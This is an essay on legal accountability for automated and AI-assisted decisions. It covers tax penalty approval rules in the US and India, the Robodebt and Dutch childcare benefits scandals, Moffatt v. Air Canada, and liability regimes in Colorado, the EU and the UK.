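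### Tax offices that say AI does not decide

The Australian Taxation Office said in November 2026 that it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or determine what taxpayers owe (Santhebennur, 2026, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*). A tax specialist had questioned how the office could have issued more than 84,000 director penalty notices in the 2024–25 financial year. These notices let the office pursue directors personally for the company's unpaid tax or pension contributions.

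The number alone doesn't prove much. If an officer spent 15 minutes on each notice, 84,000 notices would take 21,000 hours, a year's work for about 13 people. An office that size could easily spare them. The office could also produce the notices with software that follows fixed rules, which many people would not call AI.

The denial therefore leaves open whether a person considered each notice. In *Pintarich*, the same tax office sent a letter that no one had read, using only a bulk-mail template. It is also unclear what the office counts as AI. Its second commissioner, Jeremy Hirschhorn, told a parliamentary committee that it had used "what would be described as AI for decades", though he said this was separate from its data matching. A director who receives a notice would learn more from knowing who looked at her company's records, and for how long.

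In its 2026 guidelines, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, tells employees not to use generative AI for binding determinations or enter sensitive taxpayer data into it, according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The guidelines are part of the agency's internal manual, which the agency can rewrite. Taxpayers generally can't enforce the manual in court, but they can enforce a much older rule about signatures.

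### A supervisor's signature in American law

In 1998 Congress enacted section 6751(b) of the tax code because it worried that IRS agents were threatening people with penalties to make them settle disputes about the tax itself. Under the section, the IRS may not assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who made the "initial determination", or a more senior official, has personally approved it in writing. The section exempts some common penalties, including those for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

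The rule had little effect in court for almost twenty years, until *Chai v. Commissioner* in 2017. A New York taxpayer disputed a penalty for underreporting his income. The statute sets no clear deadline for the supervisor's signature, but the federal appeals court for New York reasoned that a signature would not stop agents from making empty threats if the supervisor could add it at the last moment. The court therefore required approval no later than the notice of deficiency, the formal letter that lets a taxpayer go to the Tax Court. It also held that the IRS must produce evidence of the approval as part of its case for a penalty. Because the IRS had not done so, Chai did not have to pay the penalty.

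Taxpayers then began checking the dates on approval forms. The Tax Court moved the deadline earlier, to the first formal communication of the penalty. In *Kroner*, it cancelled penalties of nearly $2 million, regardless of whether Kroner deserved them, because the supervisor had signed about three months after a letter proposing them. An appeals court reversed in 2022, holding that the supervisor could sign at any time before the IRS assessed the penalty.

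Courts have paid much less attention to what the supervisor did before signing. In *Belair Woods* (2020), the Tax Court refused to require proof of a meaningful review, because the statute asks only for written approval. A supervisor who signs on time therefore complies, however briefly they looked at the file, and a careful review does not excuse a late signature. There is a case for this approach, since judges can settle a dispute about a date from one document, while a dispute about how carefully someone read a file could take longer to resolve than the tax case itself. But it means that the signature proves little beyond who approved the penalty and when.

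The Tax Court considered the exemption for electronic calculation in *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019). A couple had claimed a frivolous deduction. An IRS program detected the problem, calculated the additional tax and a 20% penalty, and sent them a letter. When they didn't reply, the program generated a notice of deficiency. No IRS employee reviewed the penalty. The court held that the exemption applied, so no supervisor needed to approve the penalty.

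The program had applied a numerical test. This penalty generally applies if an individual understates her tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct amount, whichever is greater. Someone who owes $30,000 and reports $20,000 has understated it by $10,000, so the program adds a $2,000 penalty. A supervisor would add nothing by repeating this arithmetic. However, the taxpayer doesn't owe the penalty if she had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith. Unless she replies, the program has no information about her reasons, such as bad advice from an accountant who had seen all her papers.

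The exemption gives the IRS a reason to remove examiners from penalty decisions, even though the signature rule was intended to add a second person. If an examiner looks at the return and proposes the $2,000 penalty, her supervisor must sign, and the agency may lose the penalty over the date of the signature. The agency avoids both the requirement and the risk if no examiner looks at the return. It has other reasons to automate its letters, chiefly cost, so nobody can say how much the exemption has influenced it.

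The Treasury addressed part of the problem in regulations issued in December 2024. A penalty counts as automatically calculated if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. It stops counting as automatic if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the challenge before assessment. A supervisor must then approve the penalty. If the taxpayer can dispute a penalty in the Tax Court before paying, the supervisor may sign at any time before the IRS issues the notice that allows the dispute, which is close to the *Chai* deadline.

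This resembles the German system, in which an official examines a computerised assessment if the taxpayer gives a reason to. That division of labour is reasonable for taxpayers who open the letter and understand it. Like the British right to a review, though, it doesn't help people who don't respond, and a taxpayer who is too ill to answer may have the best excuse. The wording also leaves some of the incentive in place, because the exemption ends when an employee considers the response, not when the taxpayer sends it.

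It is uncertain how the exemption would apply to modern AI. In 1998, "automatically calculated" described programs that multiplied an underpayment by a fixed percentage. A language model could read a taxpayer's letters and conclude that she had been negligent, which is a judgement about her conduct and hard to call a calculation. But the test under the regulations is whether a program generated the notice automatically, whatever kind of reasoning it used. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an ombudsman inside the IRS, has asked Congress to require an employee to determine every negligence penalty and a supervisor to approve it. IRS software already proposes some of these penalties, for instance when a taxpayer omits a type of income that they also omitted in an earlier year.

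### One letter for 246 orders

Indian law has a similar approval rule, but courts enforce it in almost the opposite way. Under section 153D of the Income-tax Act, 1961, an officer below the rank of joint commissioner needs a joint commissioner's prior approval to issue an assessment that follows a search of the taxpayer's premises. A new income-tax statute replaced the 1961 Act in April 2026, but disputes over older assessments continue.

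Like section 6751(b), section 153D does not specify how carefully the senior officer must read the draft. Indian courts have added a requirement through the doctrine of application of mind. The Orissa High Court held in *Serajuddin* (2023) that an approval need not give elaborate reasons but must contain some indication that the senior officer examined the draft orders. In *Shiv Kumar Nayyar* (2024), the Delhi High Court upheld a tribunal's decision against an official who had approved 43 cases in one day.

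The Delhi High Court considered a more extreme case, *Ashutosh Developers*, on 15 October 2025. An additional commissioner had approved 246 draft assessments in one letter. In its operative sentence, reproduced by TaxGuru, the commissioner approved the drafts "as proposed" and directed the junior officers to issue them well before the legal time limit. The tribunal had found that this defeated the purpose of having a senior officer supervise search assessments. The High Court agreed and dismissed the tax department's appeal. It held that an approval must concern a specific case and show that the official was consciously satisfied with it.

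At half an hour for each draft, reading all 246 would have taken 123 hours, or about three working weeks. The commissioner gave no sign of having read them all, though his single letter doesn't prove that he hadn't, since he could have read every draft and then written one letter to save time. His only instruction was about the deadline, which suggests why such letters are written. Junior officers often finish their drafts shortly before the time limit expires, and the senior officer must then either approve them without reading them properly or let the tax go uncollected.

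The Indian approach is better at discouraging rubber-stamping than the American one, but mistakes have worse consequences under it. When a court finds that an approval was mechanical, it cancels the whole assessment, and by then it is often too late to issue another. A company that hid income may keep the money because of a badly worded letter. Officials also find it harder to know in advance what will satisfy a court, because "some indication" of thought is a matter of opinion, while anyone can check whether a dated form is in the file.

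### What counts as proof that someone considered the case

A court has to infer from documents whether an officer applied her mind to a decision, and it gives limited weight to her later assurances that she did. Since *Mohinder Singh Gill* (1978), Indian courts have judged an order by the reasons it contains, and an official can't justify it later by adding new reasons in an affidavit.

Mistakes are the most convincing evidence that nobody considered a case. An officer who had read the supplier's reply in *KMG Wires* would not have written that there was none. But the absence of mistakes does not show that an officer did consider the case, and the Indian rulings have mostly caught careless officers whose software also made errors. Such evidence may become scarcer. A drafting tool that takes its citations from an official database will invent fewer of them, so an officer who signs its drafts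 unread will be less likely to leave a false precedent for anyone to find.

AI also weakens the evidence that courts look for in approvals. After *Ashutosh Developers*, a commissioner could have a language model write 246 separate letters within minutes, each mentioning the company's name, the sum in dispute and one feature of the draft. Each letter would look more like an attentive supervisor's work than many honest approvals do.

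Records of what the official did are harder to fake convincingly. Like the housing agency's logs, they can show that reviews took only seconds. They can also show real work. If the commissioner sent 20 drafts back with questions and the junior officers changed 12 of them, he clearly read at least those 20. But a taxpayer usually sees only her own order, which may look normal, so she would need the court to obtain the records for the whole batch.

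Supreme Court Observer proposes that officers record any material use of AI and how they verified the output, and TaxGuru's tax officer recommends a short internal note on each important citation. A note that is only a ticked box saying "verified" can become a formality. It is more useful if it includes something another person can test, such as the paragraph of the judgment the officer relied on. An appeal officer could then open the judgment and see within a minute whether that paragraph supports the order. In *Gadiya*, this check would have exposed both the invented judgments and the real ones that the officer had cited for the wrong point.

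Neither country's approval rule lets supervisors admit that they can't read everything. A commissioner with 20 hours could carefully read 40 of the 246 drafts, those with the largest sums or an allegation of fraud, and tell the other taxpayers that only one officer had examined their cases. That might well catch more errors than signing all 246. But under section 153D, the other 206 assessments would be invalid without his approval, so he has every reason to sign them all and say that he read them.

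## Who answers when the decision was wrong

If a court finds that a commissioner approved 246 tax assessments without reading them, it can cancel the ones that taxpayers have challenged. Cancelling them doesn't discipline the commissioner or compensate a business that closed while the tax office had frozen its account. A bad decision can have several other consequences, but none of them covers everyone involved.

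| Consequence | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A court or tribunal quashes the order | The person who appealed | Everyone with the same problem who didn't appeal |
| An employer disciplines the official | Whoever signed the order or lied about it | Officials who have left, and often the managers who set the quota |
| The organisation pays | Victims who qualify for compensation | The officials responsible, since taxpayers or shareholders provide the money |
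| The developer pays | The company that built the system | The organisation that misused it |
| A minister resigns | The person in political charge | The officials, and the victims, who get no money from it |

Two scandals over welfare benefits, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands, led to several of these consequences. The Australian system mostly did division and the Dutch one calculated a risk score, so neither involved a modern language model.

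### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because it determined how much they received. The tax office knew only what they had earned over a longer period, usually a year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that the Department of Human Services averaged the tax office's figure across the fortnights and looked for overpayments.

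Suppose a student's benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full A$500 in each. She then leaves benefits for a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She owes nothing, but her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that much would have been entitled to only A$50, so the system calculates that she received A$450 too much in each of the first 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,850.

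Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court said it should have been "obvious" to the government that many people on benefits do not.

Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch between the two sets of figures as a reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department dropped most of this checking and told the recipient to explain the mismatch, in effect making her prove that she did not owe the money. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be five years old, the system could use the average.

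The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). Some victims went without food, and some took their own lives.

Appeals did little to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued. The rulings each bound the department only in that one case, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other recipients usually did not know that anyone had won.

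The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method came into use, but was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The commission also heard that officials had ignored advice questioning whether the scheme was legal.

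### What Robodebt cost, and whom

In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement that news reports valued at A$1.2 billion. Most of this was money it had wrongly taken or debts it agreed to drop. Victims received only about A$112 million in settlement payments, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Murphy approved the deal in 2021. He was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually assume "a stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

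The victims' lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the royal commission had uncovered much more evidence about what officials knew. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the new settlement at A$548.5 million. The court approved it on 23 June 2026, with A$475 million going to compensation. About 125,000 people registered for a share (Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), so the average payment is A$3,800. Those who missed the 6 March deadline get nothing from the settlement. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, several times what the government wrongly collected.

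Individual officials faced much milder consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in corrupt conduct. Both findings were for deception, not for raising false debts. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017.

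The NACC did not refer either of them for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* quotes the NACC's explanation that key admissions made during the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings. Accountability and punishment can therefore conflict, because an inquiry that makes officials explain themselves may get a fuller account, but prosecutors may be unable to use it.

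The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister (AAP's *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*). The NACC blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had left. The Greens complained that the scheme's "architects" had escaped (The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers*, 2026).

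### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials took part in the decisions and the result was at least as bad. From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of parents and accused many of them of fraud.

The demands were so large because the authority applied the law in an all-or-nothing way. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in benefits and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare bill herself, but could prove only €900 of that payment. The authority would reclaim the entire €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

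From 2013 the authority also used a risk model, trained on past applications, to choose which applications officials should examine by hand. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials were not told why the model had selected the high-risk files they received. An official who doesn't know what made a file suspicious can't tell whether the suspicion is reasonable, and may instead look harder for faults such as a missing receipt.

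The model was only part of the problem. Investigators who suspected a childminding agency of fraud sometimes stopped benefits for all its customers, in one case about 300 families, without evidence against each of them. A perfect model would have sent fewer innocent parents for examination, but the mother with €100 missing would still have had to repay €10,000 if officials had checked her case.

A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole government resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due two months later. Rutte's party won it, and he remained prime minister until 2024. By resigning, the government publicly admitted failure, but few of its members lost power for long.

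The Dutch state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and the total cost has reached billions of euros. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The fine only moved money from one part of the state to another, but the finding helped victims show what had happened. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation, partly because the state can't be prosecuted for acts of this kind.

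### A chatbot does not answer for itself

Governments eventually accepted responsibility for these systems' errors, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline tried to avoid it. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

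Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to think one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

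The decision binds no other court. The airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, so it's unclear whether it was a language model, though the reasoning doesn't depend on that. But Moffatt's case was easy because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, could calculate his loss from the fares, and had to sue only one company. Someone whose application a bank has refused because of another company's software may have none of these advantages.

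### Developer and deployer

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires human review and also sets out who is liable when software contributes to unlawful discrimination. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, documented or agreed to.

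Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000. It finds the developer 60% at fault because its software marked down applicants over 50, and the employer 40% at fault because it ignored complaints. The developer owes $60,000. Its contract may require the employer to cover any such claim, but the act makes that clause void. This is the most useful part of the provision, because a large developer could otherwise impose such a clause on every small business that buys its product. A developer can still rely on the clause if the employer used the software for a purpose it was never meant for and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Either company may also insure itself.

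The act does not itself make each company liable for the whole sum, so if the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $40,000. She must also have a claim under existing anti-discrimination law. The warehouse worker who lost her job because software miscounted her hours doesn't have one unless she can connect the error to her age, sex or another protected characteristic.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more generous to the people it covers. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, a court can presume it once the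 claimant shows it is likely. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

Suppose diagnostic software misses a tumour it should have detected, and a doctor who relied on it misses the tumour too. The patient can claim her full loss from the developer, which can't reduce what it owes her by pointing to the doctor's mistake. No liable company can use a contract to avoid compensating her. The developer therefore can't use the doctor as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, at least in this claim. The patient may separately sue the doctor or hospital for negligence under national law.

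However, the directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A refused loan, a lost job or a false tax demand causes purely financial loss, so most of the consequential decisions that concern legislatures fall outside it. A parent who becomes clinically depressed because of a false fraud accusation might claim for the depression but not for the €10,000.

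In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law to help in such cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Claimants with purely financial losses must now rely on national law, or on the GDPR's right to compensation if someone has misused their data.

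Finding the evidence can be hard even for the company that made the decision. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* notes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped a particular result. If the supplier has since updated the model, perhaps nobody can reconstruct why the earlier version refused an application. A court cannot make the company hand over records it never kept.

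### Redress in Britain

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that gaps in the law would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee says that the right to an effective remedy is in danger because people know too little about how organisations use AI and have no effective way to challenge the results. Existing laws apply mainly once a system is in use, so they place responsibility on users rather than designers. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that a person may never find out that a machine was involved, which makes it nearly impossible to complain.

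The committee wants due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, prior approval for high-risk systems, and a single regulator that people could take their concerns to. Prior approval would help the most people, since it could stop a bad system before it made any decisions, but only if the regulator had enough staff to test systems properly.

The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, defended the existing law in February. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), he said liability is the same whether an organisation uses AI or an older statistical method. People can seek compensation in court for breach of contract or for civil wrongs such as negligence, and can complain to regulators. His department stated in written evidence that organisations using AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". But he admitted that some of these routes work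 much better than others, and worried that harmful uses of automation might grow faster than regulators' capacity to deal with them.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has since given him some support. It concluded in July that English law can largely deal with harm from AI through existing rules, such as those on negligence, product liability and misrepresentation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

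The taskforce and the committee can both be right, because a person may have a good legal claim that she can't afford to pursue. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses a woman a loan, and she pays £2,000 more in interest elsewhere. If an expert would charge £10,000 to examine the software, she would be foolish to sue, even if the rules on negligence cover her case. A regulator could examine the software once on behalf of all the lender's customers. The government's position is much stronger for businesses with large contracts than for people like her.

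The government had two months, until 14 November, to answer the committee. No response had appeared by 1 December, when campaigners complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also says the deadline passed with no commitments.

### One official or the whole institution

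A legislature that wants someone to answer for AI-assisted decisions can name one official or hold the institution to account. Bovens describes these and two other ways of dealing with the problem of many hands. An outsider can hold the organisation to account as a single body, hold its head to account for everyone below, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, but it requires an investigator to find out who did what. The NACC needed evidence from more than 40 witnesses to do this for six people.

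Naming one responsible official in advance costs much less than working out afterwards who was responsible. Everyone knows whom to question, and an official who will have to explain a system has a reason to ask whether it is lawful before she approves it. Such an official might have asked in 2015 how Robodebt would affect a student who worked for half the year.

But an official can't pay A$475 million, and replacing her doesn't change the software. The law may also hold the wrong person responsible. Punishing the call-centre worker who told the student to find her payslips would have been pointless. Severe penalties, such as the Gujarat High Court's threat of contempt, may lead officials to hide their mistakes.

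The weakness of holding an institution to account is that it can compensate everyone it harmed and correct the software without anyone inside it suffering a loss. Taxpayers, including the people who received the false debts, funded the Robodebt settlements. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that fixing the system will take much more than findings against individuals. That is true, but a large settlement alone won't fix it either if the managers who ignored legal advice have moved to better jobs by the time the court approves it.

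Who should answer depends on what went wrong. A tax officer who cites a court judgment that software invented should answer for it if they had time to look it up. If the same software misleads 200 officers, the institution should compensate the victims, and the senior official who approved the software should explain why they did so. Anyone who lies about the error, however senior, should be disciplined personally, because no one can correct an error that officials are hiding.

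When a tribunal finds a fault that probably affects other people, the agency should also have a duty to find and reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal. Neither approach automatically creates this duty. Tribunal members were rejecting income averaging by 2017. Under such a duty, the department would have had to search its records for other debts based on averages, or appeal and defend the method in public. Instead it accepted each loss and kept sending demands for more than two years.
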